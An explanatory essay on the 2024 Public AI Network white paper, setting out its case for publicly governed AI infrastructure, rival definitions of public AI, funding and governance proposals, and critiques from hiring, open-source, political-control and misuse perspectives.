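# The 2024 Public AI white paper and the case for publicly governed AI

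## Who wrote the white paper and how it defines public AI

Public AI is the idea that societies should build artificial intelligence as they built libraries, railways and public broadcasting, as infrastructure that is open to everyone, accountable to the public and kept permanently in public hands. Its supporters say that a few companies build and run most advanced systems, and they doubt that regulation alone will give the public much say over them. They want public systems alongside private ones. In August 2024, the Public AI Network, a coalition of researchers, technologists and policy advocates, published a detailed early statement of the idea in the white paper *Public AI: Infrastructure for the Common Good* (Public AI Network, 2024).

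### Metagov and the Public AI Network

Metagov, a leading member of the coalition, is a US nonprofit that studies how online communities govern themselves and builds tools to help them do it. By Metagov's account, it began in 2019 with a Harvard Law School seminar on "Governing Virtual Worlds". Joshua Tan, the teaching assistant, and Louis Kang, a guest lecturer, took their plan to Lawrence Lessig, who taught the class, and the project became an independent nonprofit in January 2020. Its original statement of purpose covers games such as Minecraft, social networks such as Mastodon and blockchain platforms such as Ethereum, but does not mention AI. Tan is still Metagov's research director, according to the Ash Center's *Joshua Tan* profile.

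The white paper grew out of conversations in the summer of 2023 at DWeb Camp, an Internet Archive conference in California. Tan, Nick Garcia of the advocacy group Public Knowledge and SJ Klein of the Concordance Project had each been working on parts of the idea. Aspen Digital's *Two Years of Public AI* (2025) gives the fullest account of what followed. The three met again later that summer to lay the groundwork for the paper, and opened the network's Slack workspace in the autumn. B Cavello, who directs work on emerging technologies at Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute think tank, joined through a seat on Metagov's board. The Rockefeller Foundation began funding Aspen Digital's coalition-building in late 2023, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation also supported it. Aspen Digital organised meetings, coordinated the network week by week and helped to write the paper.

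Civic Tech Guide's *Public AI Network* (2024) lists three aims for the coalition: to get public capacity-building into debates on AI policy and funding, to coordinate research that makes public AI easier to build, and to support policymakers and technical teams who want to build it. By October 2025 the coalition had more than 350 members. Contributors to Public Knowledge's *Public AI Letter on National AI Action Plan*, a submission to the US government, included people from Public Knowledge, Metagov, Aspen Digital and Simon Fraser University.

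The repository entry for *Public AI* (2024) is dated 8 August, and the launch was on 14 August at the Library of Congress in Washington. Aspen Digital's *Building a More Public AI Ecosystem* (2024) describes an invitation-only day with 79 people from more than 60 organisations and a keynote by Lessig. In October the network issued a revision that improved the design and renamed the third of the paper's three features from "Permanently Public" to "Permanent Public Goods".

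Eight people signed the paper. Brandon Jackson and Tan were at Metagov, Cavello and Eleanor Tursman at the Aspen Institute, Garcia at Public Knowledge, Alex Krasodomski at the British think tank Chatham House, and Flynn Devine at Boundary Object Studio. Klein signed under Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. The eight say the paper does not represent the views of their institutions, so it is the network's paper rather than Metagov's.

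As far as the white paper's writers know, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders coined the term "public AI". In *Build AI by the People, for the People*, Schneier and Sanders (2023) urged the US government to fund and direct a programme to develop widely reusable models in the public interest. They argued that legislators should turn a debate about public regulation into one about public development. The idea predates the term. Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023) note in *An Alternative to Regulation* that a *New York Times* op-ed called for a public research consortium in 2019.

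### The AI stack and its economics

The white paper divides the AI stack, the equipment and work needed to deliver an AI service, into five layers. The bottom layer is compute, which means the specialised chips that do the calculating and the data centres that house them. The second is data, the text, images and other material from which a system learns. The third is models, the mathematical systems that learn patterns from the data and use them to produce an output. The fourth combines applications, the products people use, with fine-tuning, which is extra training that fits a model to a particular job. The top layer is oversight, such as auditing.

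A foundation model is a large model trained broadly enough to support many different applications, and a frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time. In 2023 Schneier and Sanders put the computing cost of a single training run for a competitive language model at more than $100 million. Inference, the running of a finished model to answer users, adds a cost with every use. In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) write that inference at scale needs a continuous supply of chips and people to manage them, while hosting a software library is comparatively trivial.

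A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. When a developer releases open weights, anyone can download them and run the model, but the developer may keep back the training data and code. *Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025) therefore reserves the term "open source model" for models released with their code, data and documentation, all under free licences. How useful either kind of openness is depends heavily on the cost of inference, or running the model. Small models of either kind will run on a personal computer, but a free download of the largest ones is of little use to a person or a school without the hardware.

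High fixed costs also shape the market. In a natural monopoly, they favour one supplier or a few, because a firm that has already paid them can serve extra customers more cheaply than a newcomer can. Water mains are a textbook case, and the Public AI Network thinks large AI models tend the same way. It proposes a public option, which is a publicly provided service that competes with private ones without replacing them, as the US Postal Service competes with private couriers. This gives people who dislike the private services an alternative, and gives private firms a price and a standard of quality to match. The network wants public options both at single layers of the stack and as complete services.

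### Three features, nine tests

The Public AI Network defines public AI by three features, which it calls a "minimum viable set of requirements". It lists three conditions under each feature, which can serve as tests.

| Feature | Tests |
|---|---|
| Public access | It widens access to essential capabilities; it levels the playing field; everyone can use it free or at cost |
| Public accountability | It puts public benefit first; it stays in line with public goals and values; the public has ultimate control |
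| Permanent public goods | It has lasting funding, provision and maintenance; it rewards shared effort; it prevents private capture |

In the Public AI white paper, access means more than publishing code. Cost, language, culture and geography can all keep people from using a tool, and the paper calls on public builders to remove those barriers for any capability that people need to take part in public life. It bases this approach on two universal services, the flat rate for letters that the United States adopted in 1851 and Britain's National Health Service, which is free at the point of use. The paper leaves each society to decide which AI capabilities deserve the same treatment.

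The Public AI white paper calls for more accountability than outside audits and transparency rules provide, though it treats those as the right tools for private firms. It says the public should take part from planning through to maintenance, and some mechanism must be able to make the developers change direction. Possible mechanisms include a public regulator, development inside a public institution, and citizens' assemblies. Accountability can also mean limiting what a public system does. It might refuse tasks that carry a high risk of use in disinformation campaigns, or keep personal data away from advertisers.

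The third feature responds to the history of online platforms. Twitter and Reddit offered near-free access to what looked like public spaces, users put in billions of hours, and when investors wanted returns, the owners began closing those spaces off. The authors expect AI companies that now give products away to do the same. Public ownership was the simple solution in the past, they write, but it may not be feasible everywhere. So they also allow philanthropic money, public-private partnerships and companies that answer to representative assemblies instead of shareholders, as long as whoever pays at the start cannot take control later. The October name change fits this position because it emphasizes lasting goods and leaves open who owns them.

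Some of these tests are much easier to apply than others. Anyone can check whether a service is free. "Ultimate control" is harder to check because someone has to say which body can overrule the developers and how, and the paper accepts very different answers. This looseness is partly deliberate. The authors explain in a footnote that they use "public" to unite a coalition and hope the word can be "vague but exciting", the phrase attached to Tim Berners-Lee's original proposal for the World Wide Web. But they also want a definition strict enough to keep companies from borrowing the label, and the two aims conflict.

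The Public AI white paper describes the ambitions behind older terms such as "responsible AI", "open source AI" and "democratic AI" as worthwhile, but argues that these terms leave unsettled the parts of development that decide whether a technology serves the many or the few. A company can therefore adopt one of these labels without giving up power.

The gap is easiest to see with open source. A company can publish a model's weights, earn goodwill, and still decide alone what to release next and on what terms. Tan and colleagues point to the licence for Meta's Llama models, which is restrictive and explicitly revocable. Publicly funded builders have a different problem. The Public AI Network argues that without public compute, they can reach the public only by releasing their model openly, and that hosting companies then profit from it while the builders keep looking for grants. This point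 came from Magnus Sahlgren, who worked on the Swedish model GPT-SW3.

Nothing enforces "responsible" AI. A firm can promise careful development and drop the promise when money runs short, and the authors cite technology companies that laid off their AI ethics staff. "Democratic" is too vague to bind anyone, because it can refer to wide use of a product or to votes over how it works. The authors expect companies to try to use "public AI" just as loosely, so they insist on all three features together. A free chatbot from a private company would not qualify, because it would meet the standard on price but not on control.

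### Rival definitions

In late 2023, Vincent and colleagues, including Tan, had defined public AI more narrowly, as publicly accessible models that governments or other public bodies fund, provide and govern. It could take the form of a public option for language models, a national AI agency or a set of library-like organisations. They pointed out that a model with the same weights can be public, private or open source, so whether it is public depends on the institution around it. Their definition allows contractors, nonprofits and even privately developed models, but requires governance by bodies accountable to the public. The white paper loosened that condition by allowing other forms of public control.

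A third definition, from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a US policy centre, is stricter about ownership. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal (2024) call for layers of the AI stack that the public sector provides, owns and operates itself. They also count utility-style regulation of private AI firms as public AI. One such rule is structural separation, which once barred American railroads from owning the coal companies whose coal they carried. In AI, it would keep chip makers, cloud providers and model developers under separate ownership. Another rule would make these firms serve all customers on equal terms.

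Writing for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, with support from the think tank Open Future, Sieker and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no question with a scale. They judge a project on its public attributes (is it accessible and open?), its public functions (does it serve public goals?) and public control, which need not mean state ownership. Their "gradient of publicness" has six levels:

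1. Companies share components, as Meta did with PyTorch, a software framework for building AI.
2. A private platform serves some public purposes, as Hugging Face does by hosting models and datasets.
3. Governments provide computing, as with the European Union's AI Factories.
4. Public or nonprofit projects provide components such as Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of voice recordings.
5. A project covers the full stack but relies on commercial compute. The example is OLMo, a fully open model that the Allen Institute for AI trained on Google's machines.
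6. The full stack is public. Spain's Alia, which the Barcelona Supercomputing Center developed on its own supercomputer, is the example.

The scale helps a government decide what to improve next, but it does less to stop companies from using the label "public AI", because even a system at the lowest level has a place on the scale.

Tan and colleagues set out four principles in 2026. Public money should pay for inference, deployment, data and later training, as well as the initial training run. Everyone should be able to build with and adapt competitive models. Publicly accountable institutions should host and maintain these models. Private firms should make commitments on openness, safety and community control. The third principle has changed the most since 2023, and its list of accountable institutions now includes governments, national laboratories, universities and nonprofits.

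These differences matter in practice, for example when a nonprofit offers a state-funded model to the public for free on computers that private firms have donated. The Public AI Inference Utility, which pools donated compute to serve models such as Switzerland's Apertus, works roughly this way.

Tan and colleagues count it as public AI and cite the utility by name. They have an interest in the utility because Tan co-founded Metagov, the fiscal sponsor of the Public AI team that runs it. Sieker and colleagues would probably put the case at level 5 if the model is fully open source, but give it a lower mark for control over compute. Under Vincent and colleagues' definition, the model might qualify, but the service would not unless a public body governed it.

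The service meets the white paper's test for price. Whether it meets the test for accountability depends on whether anyone outside the nonprofit can overrule its board. It is weakest on permanence because a donor can switch the machines off, though the Public AI Network does accept private money that comes with safeguards.

Sitaraman and Pascal would say no, and they have already rejected a stronger candidate, the National AI Research Resource. This US federal programme gives researchers access to computing, and its pilot depends on contributions from the dominant AI firms. They conclude that it is "not truly public", whereas the white paper lists it as an example of public compute.

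Schneier and Sanders would object instead to the nonprofit. They argue that nonprofits still answer to private interests, which can change without public input, as happened at OpenAI. Private machines would not trouble them much, because they see no need for governments to own cloud data centres. A government persuaded by Sitaraman and Pascal would start by buying data centres. Under Schneier and Sanders's approach, it could rent them and put a public agency in charge of the model.

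## The argument for public AI and what the paper proposes to build

A government that buys or rents data centres needs a reason to spend the money instead of writing better rules for private firms. The Public AI Network argues that a few firms come to control AI because it costs a great deal to develop and improves with use. It says these firms charge little at first, then exploit their customers once those customers are dependent. Regulation, it argues, can slow the firms down but cannot determine what they build, so a public that wants a say in that needs the capacity to build AI itself. The evidence is strongest for the high costs. The rest of the argument relies heavily on comparisons with older industries and on forecasts.

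### How a few firms gain control and keep it

The Public AI Network names four costs that keep newcomers out: computing, data, specialised staff and compliance with the law. User feedback adds to the leaders' advantage. When people rate or correct a chatbot's answers, its owner can use that feedback to improve the model, which attracts more users and produces more feedback. The network relies here on *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024), which finds high concentration at several layers of the AI stack and attributes it to the structure of the technology. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) likewise concludes that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly.

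*If open source is to win, it must go public*, a position paper by Tan, Vincent and colleagues that first appeared in 2025, gives an example of the feedback loop involving coding agents, which are AI systems that write and edit software on request. A monthly subscription is the cheapest way to use the best agents heavily, but subscribers have to work inside the company's program, which records their instructions, their corrections and the errors they run into, all of which are valuable for training. Developers who prefer an open program must pay for the same models by usage, at several times the price. Volunteers on open-source projects can therefore end up improving closed models.

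Other evidence suggests that the leaders are easier to catch. The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* argues that developers can buy training data or get it under open licences, so data does not currently keep anyone out. Sitaraman, in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the Chinese firm DeepSeek matched or beat the American giants with a fraction of their resources. If other firms can repeat this, high costs protect the leaders less than the network assumes.

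A cheap model does not necessarily attract customers, though. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) puts ChatGPT's share of the global consumer chatbot market at 79.8% in July 2025. Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, had less than 4% in France. These figures support the claim that a few firms dominate, but market share on one date cannot show that the dominance will last.

The Public AI Network predicts that cheap AI services will become traps for their users. It bases this on web browsers, search engines, social media and app stores, where firms won users with low prices and then raised charges or let quality slip. Apple's 30% App Store commission is one example. The network also points to England's privatised water companies, which it accuses of taking profits out of money meant for repairs while record amounts of waste went into the rivers.

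The comparison between AI and water is weak in one respect, because a household has only one set of pipes and cannot change its water company, while a person can open a different chatbot in a minute. A business that has built its software around one model would find it harder to switch, and how much harder depends partly on technical standards. The Public AI Network itself supports standards that let customers move their data and change models. If those worked well, they would remove much of the danger of lock-in without any public model.

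Some direct evidence comes from AI. Tan and colleagues report that Alibaba withdrew the free version of its coding tool Qwen Code in April 2026, and cite a press report that Llama 4 would be the last of Meta's openly released Llama models. Both cases show that a company can end free access whenever it likes, but not that customers wanted to leave and could not.

### Building compared with regulating

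The Public AI Network doubts regulation because AI changes faster than lawmakers can write rules, and because firms can leave a market whose rules they dislike. It says companies "often" do this, but cites only one case, Meta's decision in 2024 to withhold a version of Llama from the European Union. The World Economic Forum's *Public AI infrastructure* (2025) adds a better reason. Regulators can police a water company because contaminated water is easy to recognise as a failure, but AI has so many forms and uses that nobody can list its failures in advance.

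The network overstates the limits of regulation when it compares it to a brake that gives citizens no way to steer. A counterexample comes from a talk for Aspen Digital by Brandon Jackson, the white paper's lead author. He described how regulators gradually brought the Bell telephone monopoly under control, with measures such as caps on profit, until it was in effect a public utility. Its laboratories meanwhile produced the transistor and direct dialling. Tan and colleagues more modestly call regulation "essential" but insufficient, because it can curb harmful behaviour but does little to guarantee that people can use AI or take part in shaping it.

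In 2023, Vincent and colleagues compared governing AI through hands-off rules with building public AI systems. A government can already influence AI through direct rules, trade and competition policy, tax incentives, grants and contracts. They argue that hands-off rules don't give it practical experience of building and running a system, which would also make officials better regulators. They add that governments are practised at choosing contractors and bringing institutions together, as they did for COVID-19 vaccines and the human genome project. They also argue that a public service gives ordinary people something to use and criticise, whereas specialists usually draft the rules for an industry.

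Building AI also carries risks that regulating it does not. A government that offers a chatbot may be liable for what it tells people, and it takes on the running costs of a kind of service it has never provided. Vincent and colleagues think the biggest risk is irrelevance, because people will choose a public model only if it is good, or at least competitive. They add that an unpopular model could still train officials, give scientists a large system to study and help to develop standards. Those benefits make a reasonable case for a research programme, but an unpopular model would not hold down private prices, because a public option puts pressure on private firms only if their customers would switch to it.

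The network cites the BBC and the US Postal Service to show that public bodies can run services people want. Jackson (2024), in *Expanding Access to Public AI Models*, argues that such bodies succeed when their income depends on use. By Jackson's account, six electronics manufacturers founded the BBC, and its income depended on radio sales, so it had to make programmes that would persuade people to buy radios. London Underground advertised nights out to fill spare seats in the evenings. The post office's flat rate was expensive but connected rural places to the rest of the country. But income from use also gives social media companies a reason to keep people scrolling. The BBC has a public-interest charter as well as an audience to please, and a public AI service would presumably need both.

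The comparison is also limited because governments have usually built infrastructure where private firms left a gap. Brewminate's *Countries Are Starting to Talk about a Public AI Infrastructure*, a repost of the World Economic Forum article, likens public AI to building a second railway beside the existing one, when governments normally subsidise branch lines to remote places. The historical cases therefore support a public model for a neglected language better than they support a public rival to ChatGPT.

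The Public AI Network lists five other needs:

- **Trust:** Many people doubt that AI works for them, and public builders could set standards of responsible design for others to adopt.
- **The knowledge commons:** AI firms scrape the web, and writers and artists respond by closing off work they used to share. Public datasets could offer them fairer terms.
- **Public-sector skills:** Governments have let their technical capacity wither. They could train a new generation of staff by building systems instead of paying for licences.
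- **Global access:** Many countries cannot afford models of their own, and could use public infrastructure that others had designed for sharing.
- **Neglected problems:** The network says that recent technology investment has done more for advertising and entertainment than for housing or extreme poverty.

The network cites surveys for the first of these, which are evidence that people distrust AI but do not show that they would trust a government's AI more.

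### Three kinds of investment

A horizontal platform is a public option at one layer of the AI stack. The Public AI Network wants one at every layer, so that a company strong in computing, for example, cannot use that strength to take over models and applications. When the Network surveyed the stack in 2024, it found public examples at three of the five layers.

| Layer | Private examples | Public examples in 2024 |
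|---|---|---|
| Compute | Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure | National AI Research Resource, Empire AI |
| Expert datasets | Scale AI | None |
| Models | ChatGPT, Llama, Claude | GPT-SW3, Falcon, SEA-LION |
| Fine-tuning and applications | OpenAI's custom GPTs, Salesforce | None |
| Oversight | Companies' undisclosed auditing tools | UK AI Safety Institute |

Public compute would go to researchers and small firms. The network estimates that compute and good datasets together could cut a startup's entry costs by millions of dollars. Public models could serve people whom the large companies serve badly, as Singapore's SEA-LION does for speakers of South-East Asian languages. States can also back technical standards that keep the layers separate, following the example of TCP/IP, the rules that divided the Internet into layers.

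A vertical platform, or public AI utility, is a complete service for end users. It would compete directly with companies such as OpenAI on price, values and trustworthiness. None existed when the network wrote the paper. The network accepts that starting one might cost as much as founding a traditional utility, but expects public compute, data and models to reduce that cost considerably. A utility could also earn its own revenue by selling its service on the open market.

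The network calls its remaining category new public goods, meaning tools for problems that the market neglects. Examples include an AI tutor, very local weather forecasts and AuroraGPT, a scientific model under development at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. The most ambitious is a "Doctor AI" that would give free medical advice. Hospitals hesitate to pool their data, and the network thinks a clear public goal could persuade them. It also expects useful by-products. The US government funded ARPANET as a specialised project, and the physics laboratory CERN developed hypertext to manage its own data, yet both became foundations of the Internet and the web. These are famous successes, and the network does not count the specialised public projects that led nowhere.

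The three kinds differ in who gains from them. Tan and colleagues point out that if the public pays for inference, Meta and other companies that release open models stand to benefit, because cheaper inference shifts value to the applications built on top. A government that funded only the lower layers could therefore subsidise the firms it hoped to compete with. A public utility reduces that risk by keeping some of the applications and their income in public hands.

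### Who would control it and who would pay

The Public AI Network lists several ways to govern these systems, which give the public different amounts of power. It suggests that in a healthy democracy, a public regulator could oversee the developers from outside, or a public institution could employ them. A data trust, in which trustees manage data on behalf of the people it came from, can refuse to supply that data but has no vote on the finished model. A citizens' assembly brings together a representative group of people to deliberate, but its decisions bind the developers only if the organisation's rules make them binding. The network also wants legal rights for individuals, such as the right to contest an automated decision. It does not say which body should prevail when, for example, an assembly and a regulator disagree.

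Control also conflicts with openness. In interviews for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), some people wanted a government or nonprofit to host open AI centrally so that everyone would have safe access. Others took "open" to mean freedom from any third party's interference. The network's proposals have the same conflict. An operator can enforce limits on its own service, such as a refusal to help with disinformation, but has much less control over how people use weights they have downloaded.

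The network proposes the state as the first source of funding for the initial cost, since it can make very large investments. Private money with safeguards can add to this, and free software can reduce the amount needed. The network suggests covering running costs through transparent fees with a small markup. Governments could subsidise the fees for everyone or only for disadvantaged groups, and the service could charge more for more capable models.

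Fees are meant to free public builders from dependence on grants. In the talk for Aspen Digital, Jackson proposed that a public utility charge a "true price" that covers upkeep as well as delivery, just as a water bill helps pay to protect the river. Tan and colleagues use the example of a lighthouse that ship owners support through "light dues". They write that whether AI becomes widely accessible will depend partly on who collects the dues.

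An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose a public laboratory releases a model that businesses can use in their products free of charge, like the one announced in AI Sweden's *Open release first large Nordic language model GPT-SW3*. People send the model one billion requests a year. Each request costs 1 cent to run, private hosts charge 1.2 cents, and the laboratory needs $2 million a year to update and test the model. A public utility could charge the same 1.2 cents and use the extra 0.2 cents to cover the updates and testing.

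| Illustrative case | Users pay | Running cost | Left over | Upkeep covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free model, private hosts | $12 million | $10 million | $2 million, to the hosts | None |
| Public utility | $12 million | $10 million | $2 million, to the utility | All |
| Public utility with half the requests | $6 million | $5 million | $1 million, to the utility | Half |

Users pay the same price in every row. With private hosts, the laboratory has to find a $2 million grant each year, while the utility pays for the upkeep itself as long as enough people use it. If it received half as many requests, the utility would have to charge 1.4 cents to break even.

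If the weights are open, a private host that contributes nothing to upkeep can charge 1.1 cents, still make a profit and take the utility's customers. The utility would then need a subsidy, a licence that makes commercial hosts pay, or users willing to pay extra for public control. The maintenance share also doesn't cover the cost of training, and recovering a $20 million training bill over four years would add another half a cent to each request.

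Upkeep is already a problem. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) examines llama.cpp, software that lets people run open models on their own computers. Early investment supported ggml.ai, the company behind it, for a while but could not pay for full-time maintenance indefinitely, and another organisation later acquired the company. The study recommends public money for such software and cites a US National Science Foundation programme that already funds organisations to maintain open-source infrastructure. Public funding would spare users a fee but leave maintainers dependent on grants, a dependence Jackson wants to end.

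### What the roadmap leaves out

The Public AI Network calls its proposals a roadmap, but they include no budget, target model size or draft law. It mentions new agencies in the style of NASA or CERN as a possibility and gives no existing body any responsibility. Its only instruction on the order of work is that public options at the separate layers should start with "the most expensive components" that keep newcomers out, which in practice probably means compute. The proposals are too vague for a finance ministry to estimate their cost, though some of this vagueness is understandable in a paper addressed to many countries.

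Later documents are more specific. According to the summary in the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI as a democratic countermodel to private dominance*, Sieker and colleagues' 2025 white paper sets the target that there should always be at least one fully open-source model with abilities comparable to those of private frontier systems.

*Airbus for AI*, which Tan and Jackson wrote with Robin Berjon and Diane Coyle, comes closer to a plan. They propose that countries such as Canada, Germany, Japan and Spain pool their efforts in a joint company, as European governments once did to build aircraft. They judge that $30 million for a public model or $500 million for a public data centre is too little to compete with the leading laboratories. The company would start with four laboratories and concentrate on winning users for existing open models, then train a $2 billion frontier model later. This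 order differs from the white paper's advice for the separate layers, which was to begin with the most expensive parts.

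## How the proposal was received: supporters, critics and replies

By October 2025, fourteen months after the launch, Aspen Digital had found more than 20 references to the white paper in academic publications, civil society reports and personal blog posts. Aspen Digital was one of the organisations behind the paper, and in its total a passing mention on a blog counts the same as a study that relies on the paper's argument.

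The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, also cited the paper in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, which has one paragraph on public AI. That paragraph credits the Public AI Network with the point that public systems can direct AI towards problems in health, education and climate that markets often neglect, and cites the Vanderbilt and Bertelsmann groups for other points. These groups are connected, since the Bertelsmann white paper lists Brandon Jackson of the Public AI Network among its reviewers.

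Other writers have brought the idea to a larger audience. In May 2026 the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein suggested in *There's something else we should be worrying about* that perhaps the public should directly control at least one frontier-level model. The main critics have responded to Klein and the Vanderbilt paper rather than to the white paper, so only some of their objections apply to the white paper.

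### Hiring and pace

Glenn Lockwood, who worked in government supercomputing before he moved to the AI industry, criticised Sitaraman and Pascal in *A critique of the call for public AI* (October 2024) for assuming that a government can get experts by paying more. He thinks good engineers want competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best performers. Matching private pay would mean paying some AI staff more than the US president. Even then, he writes, they would join an organisation that acts by consensus and can do little about weak colleagues. He adds that staff trained by the government would leave once they learned what industry pays. This last point applies directly to the white paper, because the network hopes that governments can train a new generation of technical staff by building systems.

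The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, is just as doubtful that government can keep pace with AI. A week after Klein's column, the Washington Examiner (2026) published CEI's *The government has no business in AI*. CEI accepts that government is good at collecting data and sending out Social Security cheques, but it points to the failed launch of Healthcare.gov, the US health insurance website, and predicts that a government AI would be obsolete before it was finished. It also expects politicians to choose data centre sites to please voters and donors, and to add costly conditions such as union labour or American-made equipment. Lockwood rejects comparisons between AI and Healthcare.gov because AI needs much more specialised staff. If he is right, building a government AI is harder than CEI's example suggests.

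Anton Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, estimates that a coalition of governments would need $40 billion over four years to staff a frontier laboratory with about 3,000 technical employees, or roughly $3.3 million per person per year. The figure is high partly because a public project has no promising shares to offer, so it must pay in cash what American laboratories pay in stock.

Tan and colleagues call the worry about slow, badly run public projects "a valid concern". They reply that public institutions produced GPS, the internet and the Hubble Space Telescope, and that public money can support nonprofits as well as government departments. These examples don't refute Lockwood's criticism, because Lockwood agrees that the US government innovates well where companies see no profit, and Hubble had no commercial competitor.

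The point about nonprofits is stronger, and Lockwood supplies evidence for it. He praises the US Department of Energy's supercomputing programme, which relies on contractors such as UT-Battelle, the operator of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A public AI laboratory could hire in the same way. The hiring objection is therefore a bigger problem for Sitaraman and Pascal's plan, which has the public sector own and operate the systems itself, than for the white paper, which allows such partnerships.

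Engineers are still expensive when outside employers hire them, however. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose turning the two companies into national laboratories if investors abandon them. Staff would receive civil-service pay, and anyone dissatisfied could leave. This could work if the private market for AI researchers had collapsed, but it gives a government no way to recruit while other companies pay more.

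Klein's more modest suggestions avoid much of the problem because they require fewer AI specialists than building a model does. He would have the government buy compute for universities and public agencies, and guarantee a market for solutions such as new drugs, as it did for COVID-19 vaccines.

### Whether open source is enough

A government could also let open-source developers build the models. DeepSeek, Mistral and others already give away capable models, and commercial hosts run them at low prices. Schneier and Sanders themselves say the free models are only a few months behind the leading ones. One could reasonably ask why anyone should add a public bureaucracy to a system that works.

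Tan and colleagues reply that the weights are only part of a usable service. Somebody also has to pay for inference and do the post-training, which makes a model follow instructions and use tools after its initial training run. Good post-training draws on the same user feedback that helps companies with closed models stay ahead. An open model may be run by many separate hosts, each with its own records, and its developers may see none of those records. They could therefore learn little from the model's users, even if it has many.

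Supporters compare open AI to a library whose books are free but whose catalogue has grown so large that readers must hire a guide. A public host could act as that guide and pass what it learned back to the developers. Tan makes this argument in the Financial Times' *Should the public sector build its own AI?*, in favour of opening Switzerland's Apertus model to the public.

The authors also compare monthly downloads from Hugging Face in January 2026. One small Llama model had 6 million, against 900,000 for Pythia and 170,000 for a version of OLMo 3, both from nonprofits. The nonprofit LAION did much better, with 14 million for CLAP, a model that links language and sound. LAION trained its models on public supercomputers, so its success supports the case for public compute. It is weaker evidence for public hosting, since people downloaded the model from a private platform.

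The objection holds as long as companies keep releasing good open models. Users lose little if Meta stops and a Chinese laboratory fills the gap, but if most companies stop, public builders will need years to replace them. Tan and colleagues treat public investment as cheap insurance that is "very unlikely to hurt". Tarkowski and Sieker (2026) also want public AI, but are more careful. In *European Public AI*, a policy brief for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, they point out that spending on AI leaves Europe less money for other things.

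### Control by the government of the day

Public control of AI may mean control by whoever won the last election. Sitaraman and Pascal promise the government an AI system free from "the whims of powerful private citizens". Lockwood calls this promise absurd, given American campaign-finance rules and the fact that a profit seeker can become president.

In an article against nationalising AI companies or taking government stakes in them, the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, gives recent examples of government pressure on companies. The Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war. R Street expects officials with similar power over an AI company to pressure it about its models'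 answers.

Some of this does not apply to the white paper. R Street wants many models with competing perspectives, and a public option would add another. Private ownership also does not completely protect a model from political control. Leicht wrote his essay after the US government had used export controls to shut down Fable 5, the leading model at the time, which belonged to a private company.

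But a government could still interfere with the public model. A person who asks it about an election needs to know that officials have not adjusted the answer. The Public AI Network's governance options vary in how well they would prevent this. A developer inside a ministry would have little protection, while a citizens' assembly with binding powers would have more if ministers could not dissolve it or cut off its funding. The network will not have answered the objection until it chooses among these options.

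In *Airbus for AI*, Tan and colleagues suggest rotating the commissioners who regulate a public AI utility and publishing all of its costs. Joint ownership by several countries would also make it harder for one government to give orders, although the authors expect each member to favour its own companies. R Street's account of American airline regulation gives a reason for caution. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter brought in to reform the Civil Aeronautics Board, decided that the industry had captured the board so thoroughly that only abolishing it would help consumers.

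### Open access and misuse

Vincent and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that people who want to cause harm could also use a service that is open to everyone. A capable model could help someone write persuasive misinformation, make dangerous substances or find weaknesses in computer systems, and a public builder has to limit such uses while keeping access wide. One approach is to monitor how people use the model, and another is to govern how developers make it. Vincent and colleagues put more weight on the second because monitoring is hard when people run models on their own devices. They also accept that full transparency can conflict with safety, and suggest public audits for models that are too risky to disclose completely.

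Tan and colleagues acknowledge that open models are often less safe than closed ones, but they mainly blame a lack of money. Volunteers and poorly funded organisations cannot pay for enough red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Developers also make many decisions that affect safety when they choose the training data, long before anyone downloads the weights. Public funding could pay for better work at both stages, and governments could require access for auditors in return.

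This answers the charge of carelessness well, but it doesn't solve the access problem. The same money would make the model more capable, and developers can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, whatever an audit finds. Tarkowski and Sieker want something close to an open-weight frontier model, which carries much more risk than a modest model on a public website. They treat AI as a "normal technology" and focus on today's risks and dependencies. A reader who expects frontier models to become dangerous will find their plan much harder to accept.

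### Whether to race for the frontier

Supporters of public capacity also disagree about how good a public model has to be. *Airbus for AI* proposes a joint company, modelled on the aircraft maker, that would compete with the leading laboratories. In the late 1960s, European governments saw that their separate aerospace industries could not compete with Boeing. France and Germany, and later Britain and Spain, pooled money and promised orders, and each country specialised in part of the aircraft.

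Tan and colleagues propose that each country choose a private firm such as Mistral, a public laboratory or a new partnership to take part. The joint company would do the initial training of models, share chips and experts, and sell one product under a shared brand. The national organisations would adapt the models to local languages and run them in local data centres, much as national airlines fly the aircraft that Airbus builds.

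The authors think ten people could build a first version from existing open models in three months with about $150,000 of computing, compared with $2 billion for the later frontier model.

They also suggest that the national organisations could become regulated utilities. A regulator would let each utility earn an approved return on what it had spent on infrastructure, and in exchange the utility would have to offer everyone affordable access. Water companies recover their costs this way over decades, but AI models go out of date quickly, so the authors propose recovery over two or three years. Before any return, a $2 billion asset would cost customers $67 million a year over 30 years but $667 million a year over three, so the utility would need a lot of paying customers very soon.

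The comparison with Airbus is weakest on finding customers. Airbus sold to a small number of airlines and militaries, and governments could guarantee some of the demand. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this is harder with hundreds of millions of AI users. They also cite the European cloud project Gaia-X and the Swedish battery maker Northvolt as warnings about politically driven projects. They want milestones and a plan for closing the company if it fails.

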